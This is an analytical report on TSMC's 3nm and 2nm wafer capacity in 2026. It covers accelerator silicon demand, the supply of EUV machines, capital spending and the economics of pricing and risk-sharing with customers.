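Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which passes data between the memory dies above and the accelerator. For HBM4, which Rubin uses, memory makers have moved this die from memory processes towards logic processes. Base dies could come to use a large number of leading-edge wafers. A rack with 72 GPUs has 576 HBM stacks, and at roughly 100 mm² each, their base dies cover 57,600 mm², half the area of the GPUs' compute dies.

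The first HBM4 base dies use processes older than N3, so they don't add to the N3 shortage. A later move to N3, perhaps for base dies that memory makers customise for one accelerator, would raise the rack's N3 area by 33–40%. The number of wafers needed would rise by less, because small dies yield better.

### CPU demand from AI agents

A chatbot mostly runs a model, which it does on accelerators. An AI agent also executes code, searches files and queries databases, which it does on CPUs. In July 2026 TSMC told investors that agents were making CPUs important again in AI data centres, on top of the demand for accelerators. 张 reports that in October TSMC's Wei repeated the point and added that demand for network chips was also growing.

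TSMC gave no figure, and it has an interest in describing demand as broad. But SemiAnalysis had reported the same trend in March. Chiam and colleagues wrote that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs was gradually rising because of data preparation, task coordination and reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

The NVL72 rack has one Vera for every two GPUs. If customers wanted one for each GPU, each rack would need another 36 Vera compute dies, or 28,800 mm², which would raise the N3 area in the estimate by 16–20%. Nvidia also announced a dense Vera rack called ETL256 in March. If the 256 in its name is the number of processors, each rack has about 205,000 mm² of compute dies, more than the entire NVL72 estimate.

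Some of this demand can be met without N3 wafers. Google pairs its TPU 8t and 8i with its own Axion processors and the TPU 8tx with AMD's EPYC. Operators can also run many agent tasks on older CPUs.

### More computation from the same area

Newer chips get more work out of each square millimetre, which offsets some of the growth in silicon. Blackwell and Rubin make a good comparison because both have two dies near the reticle limit. The figures below come mainly from Chu and colleagues:

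| | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Area of large compute dies | about 1,600 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | about 1 |
| Transistors | about 210 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |
| Peak 4-bit computation, petaflops | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Peak 16-bit computation | – | – | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8 | 22 | 2.75 |
| Maximum power, watts | 1,000–1,400 | 2,300 | 1.6–2.3 |

From Blackwell to Rubin, compute-die area per package hardly grew, while peak performance per unit of area rose 3.5-fold for 4-bit numbers and 1.6-fold for 16-bit numbers. Rubin therefore needs 29% as much compute-die area as Blackwell for the same peak computation at 4 bits, and about 62% as much at 16 bits.

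Rubin achieves the 3.5-fold gain with 1.4 times as many processing blocks, a 25% higher clock speed and twice as many 4-bit operations per block in each clock cycle. The doubling also applies to 8-bit numbers but not to 16-bit ones, so more than half of the gain depends on whether a model can work with less precise numbers. Some of the rest depends on Rubin's ability to draw about twice as much power.

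Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for running models, which would be a fivefold gain. The chip reaches that speed only by skipping zeros in the data, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this method will work well, so the 35-petaflop figure is better for comparing silicon.

Actual gains are often smaller than peak gains. According to NVIDIA, memory usually limits speed when a model generates text. Memory bandwidth rose 2.75-fold, to 22 terabytes per second, but Chu and colleagues expected early Rubins to reach only about 20, a 2.5-fold rise. The TPU 8i, like Rubin, has two compute dies on the N3 family, but its peak is only 10.1 petaflops at 4 bits, so the number of dies is a poor measure of computing power across companies.

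Without a new node or number format, designers have to rely more on adding silicon area to raise performance. The four-die Rubin Ultra would have doubled Rubin's performance by using twice the silicon.

Rubin's compute dies are made on N3, while Blackwell's were made on N5. Replacing a Blackwell with a Rubin therefore always increases N3 demand, even if the Rubin does three times the work, because the wafers saved are on N5.

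Once most accelerators are on N3, demand for silicon rises if customers' demand for computation grows faster than performance per unit of area. From Blackwell to Rubin, about two years apart, performance per unit of area improves by 26% a year at 16 bits and 87% a year at 4 bits. At those rates, customers would need twice the compute-die area every two years if their demand for computation grew 3.2-fold in that time at 16 bits, or sevenfold at 4 bits.

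## TSMC's 3nm and 2nm capacity and how fast it can grow

By the best available estimates, TSMC is ending 2026 with capacity for about 180,000 N3 wafers and 100,000 N2 wafers a month. N3 capacity grew by roughly 45% during the year because TSMC converted N5 tools and got more out of existing lines. The new N3 factories it has announced will not start opening until 2027. Further growth depends increasingly on new factories, which need finished cleanrooms and then EUV machines that memory makers also want.

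### Estimates of monthly capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity by node, so the available figures come from newspapers and analysts, who rely mostly on unnamed people at TSMC's suppliers. TechNode (2026), a news site that covers Chinese technology, put 3nm capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. In early August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reported a forecast by Taiwan's Economic Daily News of 3nm and 2nm capacity at the end of the year. A day later, 钛媒体's *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速，Q4或可冲击18万片* (2026) reported very similar numbers from the investment firm Wedbush.

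Two September reports gave different year-end targets for TSMC's N2 capacity. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cited plans TSMC had shared with suppliers to reach 90,000 wafers a month. Two weeks later, *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* (董, 2026) relayed a newer Economic Daily News report that TSMC was now aiming for 120,000. Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had reportedly raised their N2 reservations by 10–20%.

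| Source | Origin of the figures | N3 wafers per month | N2 wafers per month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | Supply chain | 160,000–175,000 in Q2 2026 | – | Capacity |
| TechNode, 5 August | Economic Daily News | 180,000 by end of 2026 | nearly 100,000 by end of 2026 | Capacity for N3, production for N2 |
| 钛媒体, 6 August | Wedbush | 180,000 by early Q4 2026 | 50,000–60,000 in first half of 2026; over 80,000 by early Q4; nearly 100,000 by year-end | Wafer starts |
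| 정, 14 September | United Daily News | 120,000–130,000 at end of 2025; 180,000 at end of 2026; 210,000 by mid-2027 | 90,000 at end of 2026; 110,000 by mid-2027 | Production |
| 董, 28 September | Economic Daily News | nearly 180,000 in Q4 2026; 200,000–210,000 in 2027 (Tainan only) | 120,000 at end of 2026 | Capacity |

Capacity, wafer starts and production are nearly equal on a full line of steady size, but they can differ widely on one that is growing fast, because the wafers finished today entered the factory at least three months ago.

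Four of the five reports give 180,000 for N3, but they are not four independent estimates. Two come from the same newspaper, and Wedbush's figures are so close to that newspaper's that both may have used the same contacts.

In SemiAnalysis's March model, Chiam and colleagues put smartphone wafer starts on N3 at 437,000 for 2026 and the AI share of N3 at just under 60%. If N3 averaged 165,000 wafers a month, or about 2 million for the year, phones would take 22% and PCs and everything else nearly a fifth, which is a believable split. This rough check can only rule out much lower estimates, because phones and AI chips alone would fill the line at about 90,000 wafers a month.

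TSMC's sales suggest that N2 output was still small in the middle of the year. TSMC reported that N2 brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter and N3 brought in 30%. An N2 wafer almost certainly costs at least as much as an N3 wafer, so TSMC sold at most about a tenth as many N2 wafers as N3 wafers. If it sold 160,000–175,000 N3 wafers a month, it sold no more than about 17,000 N2 wafers a month. Wedbush's estimate of N2 wafer starts for the first half of the year is three times as high.

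Production time explains part of the difference, because wafers that TSMC started in spring reached customers in summer or later. The ramp may also have been slower than analysts expected. S&P Global (2026) found that second-quarter N2 revenue was about 51% below the consensus forecast. In the third quarter, N2's share of revenue rose to 8%, compared with 33% for N3. If TSMC sold around 175,000 N3 wafers a month, it could have sold up to about 42,000 N2 wafers a month.

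TSMC is ramping up five N2 plants at once, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*, reported in late July that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month, so the five would make 100,000 if each reached that level. A reasonable estimate for N2 is therefore 100,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026, with a range of 90,000 to 120,000. Finished wafers will not reach that rate until spring 2027.

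### More N3 wafers from existing factories

According to 정's figures, TSMC's monthly N3 capacity rose by 50,000–60,000 wafers during 2026. In April, TrendForce (2026) reported Wei as saying that TSMC has historically stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its target, but made an exception for N3 because of AI demand.

In July TSMC said it was increasing N3 output without new buildings by converting N5 tools in Taiwan to N3, raising productivity at all its factories and sharing capacity among N7, N5 and N3.

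TSMC can convert N5 lines to N3 because the two nodes use many of the same kinds of machine, including EUV scanners. It has to clear N5 production off the tools, adjust or rearrange them, and prove that they can make N3 wafers with good yield. Conversion still saves a lot of time because the cleanroom is already built and the EUV scanners are already in it.

Higher productivity means that the same tools process more wafers, for example by running faster or stopping less often for maintenance. Toolmakers sell upgrades for this purpose, and ASML's managers described strong demand for them in existing factories on the company's July earnings call, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The upgrades cover all of ASML's EUV models and its immersion machines, which pattern the less demanding layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

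TSMC can also move part of the work to other factories. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), summarising SemiAnalysis's findings, reported that TSMC was already doing this with certain process layers. The upper layers of wiring are the most likely candidates, because they are much coarser than the transistors and older tools can make them.

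A factory's utilisation can exceed 100% if another factory does some of its work. Suppose its tools for upper wiring can handle 100,000 wafers a month, while all its other tools can handle 110,000. Its rated capacity is 100,000. If another factory does the upper wiring for 10,000 wafers a month, the first factory can process 110,000, and its utilisation is 110%. Sending out more wiring work would not increase output further, because the first factory's other tools would already be full. The method therefore gives a modest increase, and only while the other factory has spare tools.

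S&P Global put TSMC's company-wide utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter, about four percentage points above the consensus. That figure includes older nodes, where demand was weak outside a few products such as power-management chips and sensors, so utilisation on N3 was probably higher.

### What conversion costs N5 customers

In July TSMC didn't say how many N5 wafers it was giving up to make more N3 wafers. It will probably gain fewer N3 wafers than it gives up in N5 wafers, because an N3 wafer needs more processing. If an N5 wafer needs 14 EUV exposures and an N3 wafer needs 20, the EUV machines that processed 10,000 N5 wafers a month can process only 7,000 N3 wafers.

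That can still be a good exchange for AI. A Blackwell on N5 and a Rubin on N3 have about the same compute-die area, so at equal yields, moving those machines to N3 would mean 30% fewer GPUs. But each Rubin does 1.6 to 3.5 times as much computation, so the total would rise by 12–145%. (This counts only the GPU dies.)

A customer whose chip is on N5 gets no such benefit and has to compete for fewer wafers or redesign the chip for another node. So far there is little sign of a large cut in N5 wafers. Between the second and third quarters, N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 33% to 28%, while TSMC's total revenue in dollars grew by 16%. If wafer revenue grew in line with the total, N5 revenue fell by only about 1%. The number of wafers could have fallen somewhat more if prices rose.

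Demand for N5 was also strong while TSMC was converting N5 capacity. S&P Global reported that second-quarter N5 revenue beat expectations by 6%. The conversion will become easier, probably from 2027, as Nvidia replaces Blackwell with Rubin and needs fewer N5 wafers.

### New factories and their opening dates

In April TSMC announced plans for three more N3 factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added a fourth. 张 reported the following dates from the October call:

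| N3 factory | Start of volume production | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new factory | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Building finished, tools going in |
| Tainan, second new factory | First half of 2028 | Newly announced |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | On schedule |

TSMC's start dates for new capacity have been fairly reliable so far in 2026. Focus Taiwan reported in April that the first new Tainan lines would start in the first half of 2027, and TSMC repeated that date in October. Arizona's start date moved slightly earlier, from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter.

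These four factories are part of a larger programme. Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction and that it would build 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. Those numbers include advanced packaging plants, so they can't be used to calculate logic wafer capacity.

A new factory also makes few wafers at first. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and three quarters later it brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue. By the earlier estimate, an accelerator takes 23 weeks to go from blank wafer to sale, so a wafer that Arizona starts at the beginning of July 2027 would become a product in December. The new Tainan factory could contribute a little more in 2027, depending on when in the first half it opens.

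정's figures show monthly N3 capacity growing by 30,000 wafers between the end of 2026 and mid-2027, which puts a rough limit on the new Tainan factory's early contribution. Even if all of that growth came from the factory and none from further conversions, it would equal only a sixth of the N3 capacity TSMC already had.

### The growth rates TSMC has given

At its 2026 North American technology symposium, TSMC gave growth rates instead of wafer numbers. According to 董, deputy co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou said N2 capacity would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. He also said N2's first-year output would be 45% higher than N3's was in 2023.

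Growth of 70% a year for two years multiplies capacity by 2.9. N2 would grow from 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 290,000 at the end of 2028. But TSMC may have been comparing annual averages rather than year-end capacity. If N2 starts averaged 55,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, 70,000 in the third quarter and 90,000 in the fourth, the average for the year was about 67,500, and the same growth rate would give an average of 195,000 in 2028.

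In October Wei said that annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027, which is faster than 70% growth. More than doubling an average of 67,500 wafers a month would bring it above 135,000. That is hard to reconcile with 정's figure of 110,000 for mid-2027, unless growth speeds up sharply afterwards. It fits better with 董's report that N2 would reach 120,000 by the end of 2026. Alternatively, TSMC's figure for 2026 may be lower than Wedbush's starts suggest, in which case doubling it would take fewer wafers.

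The symposium's other growth rate was 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. 董 applied it to N3 alone, but the Goldman Sachs analyst Evelyn Yu, who raised it on the July call, applied it to N3 and N5 together. Her version makes more sense because N3's first year of output was 2023, so a growth rate for N3 alone would start from almost nothing in 2022.

Combined N3 and N5 capacity would roughly triple in five years. This rate understates N3's growth, because converting a line from N5 to N3 adds nothing to the combined total and may reduce it. By 정's figures, N3 capacity alone grew 38–50% in 2026.

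When Yu asked whether the symposium's rates still held, Wei at first didn't remember giving them, then answered, "Okay, now is bigger," without giving new numbers. The October statement about doubling N2 supports his answer for one year, though it could also mean that TSMC has brought forward some of the growth planned for 2028.

### Cleanrooms first, then tools

Before tools can go into a new factory, its cleanroom needs a stable power supply and systems for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. TSMC then has to connect and calibrate the tools and run test wafers until yields are good enough.

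At TSMC's second Arizona factory, at least 14 months will pass between the end of construction and the start of volume production. Construction was complete by mid-April 2026. Tool installation, which an earlier TSMC statement copied on the forum SemiWiki had scheduled for 2026, was still going on in October. Volume production will start in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

The second new factory in Tainan has a very tight schedule by that standard. TSMC announced it in mid-October 2026 and plans to start production in the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months later. If equipping it took as long as in Arizona, TSMC would have almost no time left to build it. Work on the site may have begun before the announcement, or TSMC may expect to work faster in Tainan, where it has an experienced workforce and nearby suppliers. It could also open a small part of the factory first.

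In March, SemiAnalysis blamed the N3 shortage on a lack of cleanroom space. It expected that TSMC couldn't meet all demand for at least two years, or until about March 2028, according to The Decoder. That fits the factory dates, since two of the four new N3 sites don't open until 2028. As TSMC finishes the buildings, its capacity will depend more on the supply of chipmaking tools.

### How many EUV machines the expansion needs

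EUV machines are the easiest tools to check, because there is a single supplier and it publishes its output. The number that a factory needs is:

**Machines = (wafers per month × EUV exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × share of time in use)**

An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine. The number of exposures per wafer varies with the process and the chip design, and the machine's speed depends on how much light each layer needs. The values below are therefore assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

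In the middle case, each wafer needs 20 exposures. A machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so one machine does 150 × 730 × 0.8 = 87,600 exposures a month. A line of 10,000 wafers a month needs 200,000 exposures, which takes 2.3 machines.

| Case | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Share of time in use | Machines per 10,000 monthly wafers |
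|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Favourable | 15 | 200 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Middle | 20 | 150 | 80% | 2.3 |
| Unfavourable | 25 | 120 | 70% | 4.1 |

In July ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 low-NA EUV systems, the standard type, in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028, but had not committed to the second increase. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) translates this into about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

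TSMC can't have all of these machines. A blog post, *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026), gives 51% as the memory makers' share of ASML's shipments in the first quarter of 2026. This is a weak source, and the percentage may cover all kinds of machine and not just EUV. If half of the EUV machines go to memory, the middle case gives the following:

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | New monthly wafers if all made logic | New monthly wafers if half made logic |
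|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | about 65 | 285,000 | 140,000 |
| 2027 | about 85 | 370,000 | 185,000 |
| 2028 | up to about 110 | 480,000 | 240,000 |

정's figures show TSMC adding capacity for 50,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2027, 30,000 on N3 and 20,000 on N2. At that pace, TSMC would add 100,000 wafers a month over a full year and need about 23 new machines in the middle case. If half of ASML's 2026 output goes to logic, about 32 machines would be available, leaving about nine for Intel, Samsung's foundry business and other logic makers. TSMC would need only 11 machines in the favourable case but 41 in the unfavourable case, more than the entire logic share.

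TSMC probably needs fewer new machines than this formula gives, because some of the new N3 capacity uses machines from converted N5 lines. Upgrades to older machines reduce the need further. But TSMC also needs machines to develop A14 and prepare its first A14 lines.

More advanced lithography machines won't ease the shortage soon. ASML sells a high-NA EUV machine that prints finer patterns, but TSMC doesn't plan to adopt it until 2030. It also exposes only half the usual area at once, which makes large accelerator dies harder to print.

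### Competition for the machines

Memory makers could take a growing share of EUV machines. According to Statementdog, ASML's managers expected sales to memory customers to grow by 75%, because those customers are expanding production of both HBM and ordinary memory, and each new memory generation uses more EUV and immersion layers. A machine used to make HBM still helps accelerator output if memory is the scarcer input, but it doesn't add logic wafers.

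ASML can expand production faster than TSMC can build a factory, and its planned output increases for 2027 and 2028 need no new cleanrooms of its own. In April it expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and three months later it raised the number to 65. The five extra machines would be enough for 22,000 logic wafers a month in the middle case.

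However, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that customers had booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML raises 2026 forecast* (2026). ASML's plans also allowed for a new customer, Elon Musk's Terafab. A chipmaker that decides now to expand further would probably have to wait for a 2028 machine, get another customer's place in the queue or do more with the machines it has.

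Tools other than EUV scanners could also run short. TSMC needs immersion machines too, and ASML planned to make about 130 of them in 2026, with the same 30% increases as for EUV. Immersion production started 2026 slowly because ASML had seen much weaker demand during 2025. Toolmakers plan output well ahead, so they can be unprepared when chipmakers change their plans. A production line also needs etching and deposition tools from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

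### Is tool supply a bottleneck?

TSMC spoke more cautiously about tool supply as the year went on. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company worked with suppliers well in advance and did "not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". In October he again stressed early planning with suppliers but acknowledged that tool supply was tight, according to 张.

Both statements can be true, because Huang was talking about TSMC's own plans. A company that ordered its machines early can receive them on time but be unable to get more, and it can carry out its plans in full and still not make enough for its customers. In July, the Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders asked whether demand for N3 and newer nodes exceeded supply by more than 30–50%. Wei declined to give a number but called the shortfall "a very big gap".

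TSMC also had a reason to sound confident, because it was announcing a larger capital budget on the same call. Its Arizona factory is better evidence than either statement. In October, while tools were being installed there, TSMC moved the factory's opening forward, so a shortage had not delayed it by then. The factories due in 2028 are more at risk from a shortage. TSMC announced the second Tainan site three months after ASML had described its EUV capacity through 2027 as nearly full, and the site will need most of its machines before the end of 2027.

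## How TSMC decides how much to build and what to charge

Most of TSMC's spending on new factories today is for wafers it will produce in 2028 and 2029, so it has to predict demand that far ahead. TSMC bears nearly all of the loss if it builds too much, but its customers lose more than it does if it builds too little. It has raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, but it still assumes its customers need less than they say, and it doesn't raise prices enough to make them ask for less.

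### Who pays for an idle factory

TSMC has to spend heavily on a leading-edge factory, or fab, before the fab earns any money. Each fab that TSMC is considering in Texas would cost $20 billion or more, according to *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026). *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes Wei as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC then deducts the cost from its profits over several years as depreciation, and the deduction is the same whether the fab is full or empty.

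An invented example shows why TSMC and its customers want different amounts of capacity. Suppose a $20 billion fab depreciates evenly over five years, at $4 billion a year. If the fab is full, TSMC earns $7 billion a year after running costs, or $3 billion after depreciation, and its customers make $10 billion a year from the chips. If the fab is empty, TSMC loses $4 billion a year and its customers lose nothing.

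| Yearly result (invented) | TSMC | Customers | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fab built, demand arrives | +$3 billion | +$10 billion | +$13 billion |
| Fab built, no demand | −$4 billion | 0 | −$4 billion |
| Fab not built | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If demand arrives with probability p, TSMC's expected gain from the fab is 3p − 4(1 − p) billion dollars a year, which is positive only when p is above 57%. Its customers can expect to gain whenever p is above zero. For TSMC and its customers together, the fab is worth building when p is above 24%. If p is 40%, TSMC would be right not to build the fab, even though the expected gain for TSMC and its customers together is positive.

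TSMC's actual profits are high, which ought to make it more willing to build. Its operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 郑. If the full fab in the example earned $6 billion a year instead of $3 billion, TSMC would build at any probability above 40%. It can also reuse some of its tools if demand for one node disappoints, as the conversion of N5 lines shows. But spare capacity would weaken its prices on every other wafer, and a shortage costs TSMC less than in the example because customers with no other supplier often wait and buy later.

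### Capital spending since 2021

TSMC increased its capital spending sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage and a period of optimism about 5G. According to Stratechery, spending then stayed roughly flat and fell in 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off the AI boom. SemiAnalysis notes that spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

| Year | Capital spending | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
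| 2024 | about $30 billion | Calculated from 2025 growth |
| 2025 | $41 billion, up 37% | Stratechery |
| 2026, budget in January | $52–56 billion | Company |
| 2026, budget in April | close to $56 billion | Company |
| 2026, budget since July | $60–64 billion | Company |
| 2027 | $75 billion on average; Goldman Sachs $85 billion, UBS $90 billion | Analysts' forecasts |

In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but kept its July capital spending budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget's midpoint of $62 billion is 51% more than TSMC spent in 2025, so spending is growing only slightly faster than sales. TSMC's results and forecasts imply 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. Capital spending would be 35% of that, compared with about 34% of revenue in 2025, so by this measure TSMC is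 taking barely more risk than it did the year before.

On the October call, TSMC also promised to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. That target is easy to meet because spending in the previous three years totals roughly $100 billion, and 2026 and 2027 alone would come to $137 billion if the average forecast 张 reports is right. TSMC can also slow its largest announced investment, $265 billion for Arizona, if demand weakens. Wei told analysts in July that the schedule would depend on the market.

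Some of the increase in the 2026 budget pays for higher prices instead of more tools. When an analyst asked in July what had changed since January, Wei named demand as the most important reason and inflation as the second: "Now we buy the tools with inflation price." TSMC did not say how much of the increase came from each. The budget's midpoint rose by $8 billion, or 15%. If everything in the budget cost 5% more than TSMC had assumed in January, the new midpoint would buy what $59 billion would have bought before, a real increase of about $5 billion. At 10% inflation, the real increase would be only $2.4 billion, and at 15% it would disappear. TSMC orders tools well in advance, so it probably bought some of them at older prices.

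Only part of the budget goes into leading-edge wafers. TSMC assigns 70–80% of it to advanced processes, or $43–50 billion at the midpoint of the budget range. Another 10–20% goes to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei said that the company moves money between the front end and the back end as bottlenecks appear, and that it had to spend more on testers because they had run short.

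### Ben Thompson's case for competition

In *TSMC Risk*, Thompson calls TSMC the "brake" on the AI build-out. His argument runs as follows:

1. Cloud companies could sell more AI computing than they can supply. Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors so in late 2025.
2. What they lack is chips. Wei said in January that cloud companies had arranged their power supply years earlier and had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.
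3. The shortage goes back to TSMC's flat spending after 2021, because fabs take years to build.
4. TSMC's caution is rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which don't fall when demand does.
5. The risk doesn't disappear when TSMC declines to build. It passes to the cloud companies as lost revenue, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars.
6. Asking TSMC to build more means asking it to take that risk back, which it has already refused to do. It will build more only if it fears losing business to a competitor.

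The evidence for a general shortage is good, although cloud executives have a reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, since it justifies their spending. Thompson's account of how the shortage arose is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that packaging and then memory, not wafers, were the main limits through 2025. TSMC's flat budgets may have limited packaging, which they also fund, but they didn't cause the memory shortage. His argument fits 2026 onward better, because accelerators now take so much of TSMC's N3 capacity.

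Competition could make TSMC either more or less willing to build the fab in the example above. Suppose TSMC would lose $3 billion a year of existing profit to a rival if demand arrived and it hadn't built the fab. Building would then be worthwhile at any probability above 40% instead of 57%. But a rival's fab would also make TSMC's own more likely to stand empty. If the rival's fab cut the probability of TSMC filling its own from 50% to 35%, TSMC would still not build. Total capacity could rise even so, because the rival would have built its fab, and Thompson's argument relies on that as well.

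Wei's later statements partly support Thompson. In July he said that TSMC considered the competition every time it thought about business. In October, 张 reports, he said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business opportunities to others. But customers were also asking for more wafers, and Morningstar read the July budget increase as a response to cloud companies' higher budgets for 2027. The budget alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from fear of Samsung and Intel.

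### How TSMC tests its customers' forecasts

TSMC defends its caution by saying that customers' forecasts add up to too much. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He said chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC makes its own judgement, which might be wrong.

Honest forecasts can overstate demand when designers count the same order. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy a million accelerators and two designers each expect to win 70% of the order. Together, they will ask TSMC for enough wafers to make 1.4 million. TSMC can find the error only by talking to the cloud company, so it also consults its "customers' customers". It then compares these requests with its own estimate of the whole market. It also knows which products designers plan to make on each node, because they commit to a process years ahead.

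The checks became more intrusive during 2026. In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about the budget and had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the companies they supply. By July, TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. In October, it said it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centres in the United States, and that the results so far were good.

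There was some reason to doubt that US data centres would open on schedule. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that builders had started on only half of those due to open in 2026. A stronger claim, that half of the year's capacity would be delayed or cancelled, had spread since April. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and argue that analysts should go through the filings for each site. TSMC's teams similarly inspected individual sites, but the company hasn't published what they found.

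Site visits can show whether customers will be able to install the chips they receive in the next year or so. They are much less useful for predicting demand in 2028 and 2029, when wafers from the fabs now under construction will be on sale. Demand then will depend on whether AI services earn enough to pay for more data centres. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. He also expects the shortage to end at some point. Wang reported in June that he thought the supply chain would reach a balance, because companies did not want "to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year".

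### Why prices don't remove the shortage

In a simple market, TSMC would raise the price of N3 wafers until customers wanted no more than it could make. The price would have to rise a long way, because logic silicon is a small part of what an accelerator costs. The table assumes a wafer price of $20,000 and uses the earlier estimates of chips per wafer:

| Chip | Chips per wafer | Silicon cost per chip | After a 15% rise | After a fivefold rise |
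|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone chip, 100 mm² | 579 | $35 | $40 | $173 |
| Accelerator with two 800 mm² dies | 14 | $1,430 | $1,640 | $7,140 |
| Rubin, at SemiAnalysis's implied rate | 6.5 | $3,080 | $3,540 | $15,380 |

Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a 15% rise in wafer prices would hardly affect orders. A fivefold rise would hurt buyers, but many would still pay. The same rise would add $138 to the cost of a phone's main chip, making many phones commercially unviable. Raising prices enough to balance supply and demand would therefore work largely by driving out the makers of cheaper products.

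Wei has ruled out sudden increases of that size. In July he said that customers could not survive them and that he didn't want to squeeze anyone out of the market. Restraint also serves TSMC's own interests, because higher prices would add almost no wafers for two years or more, while giving customers a strong reason to help a rival foundry. Designers would also be less willing to commit to TSMC's processes years ahead if they expected it to exploit every shortage.

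Press reports have put the rise in N3 prices at up to 15%, a figure TSMC has not publicly confirmed. Such a rise seems to conflict with what Wei told shareholders in June, when, as Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time…’*, he said he would keep prices stable and refrain from price hikes. On the July call, though, he rejected only sudden jumps, and said TSMC would "earn our value" and needed a gross margin high enough to pay for expansion. A 15% rise that customers knew about in advance would fit that policy, but not a literal reading of the June promise.

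By October TSMC had taken a firmer tone, telling investors that a growing share of the supply chain's value would go to chips, both for its customers and for itself. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard the company assert its bargaining power more openly. Neither statement confirms a particular price. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third, but this doesn't show what TSMC charged, because margin also depends on costs, utilisation and the expensive ramp of N2.

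If the reports are right, a 15% price rise on N3 alone would add about 5% to TSMC's wafer revenue but do little to reduce the shortage. Even if demand were only 30% above supply, the low end of the range that Sanders put to Wei in July, customers would have to cut their orders by 23% to match supply. AI companies are unlikely to do that because of an extra few hundred dollars per chip, so TSMC has to decide which customers get the wafers.

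### Sharing the risk with customers

Customers could persuade TSMC to build more by taking on part of the risk, either by paying for wafers in advance or by promising to pay for a minimum number whether or not they needed them. Suppose the customers in the earlier example agreed to pay TSMC $2 billion a year if the new fab stood empty. TSMC's possible loss would fall from $4 billion a year to $2 billion, and it would build if the probability that the fab would be used was above 40%, instead of 57%. The customers would still gain on average as long as that probability was above 17%.

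TSMC needs binding purchase commitments from customers more than it needs their cash. At the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, twice its capital budget for the year, so a prepayment that it had to return in a slump would change little. A binding commitment would change its incentives, but only if the customer could still pay during a collapse in AI demand, when many of TSMC's customers would be in trouble at once. Customers also have a reason to let others commit first, because any of them can ask for a fab's wafers once it exists. A company that guarantees the fab's cost will therefore want a reserved share of its output, which would limit TSMC's freedom to divide that output among customers.

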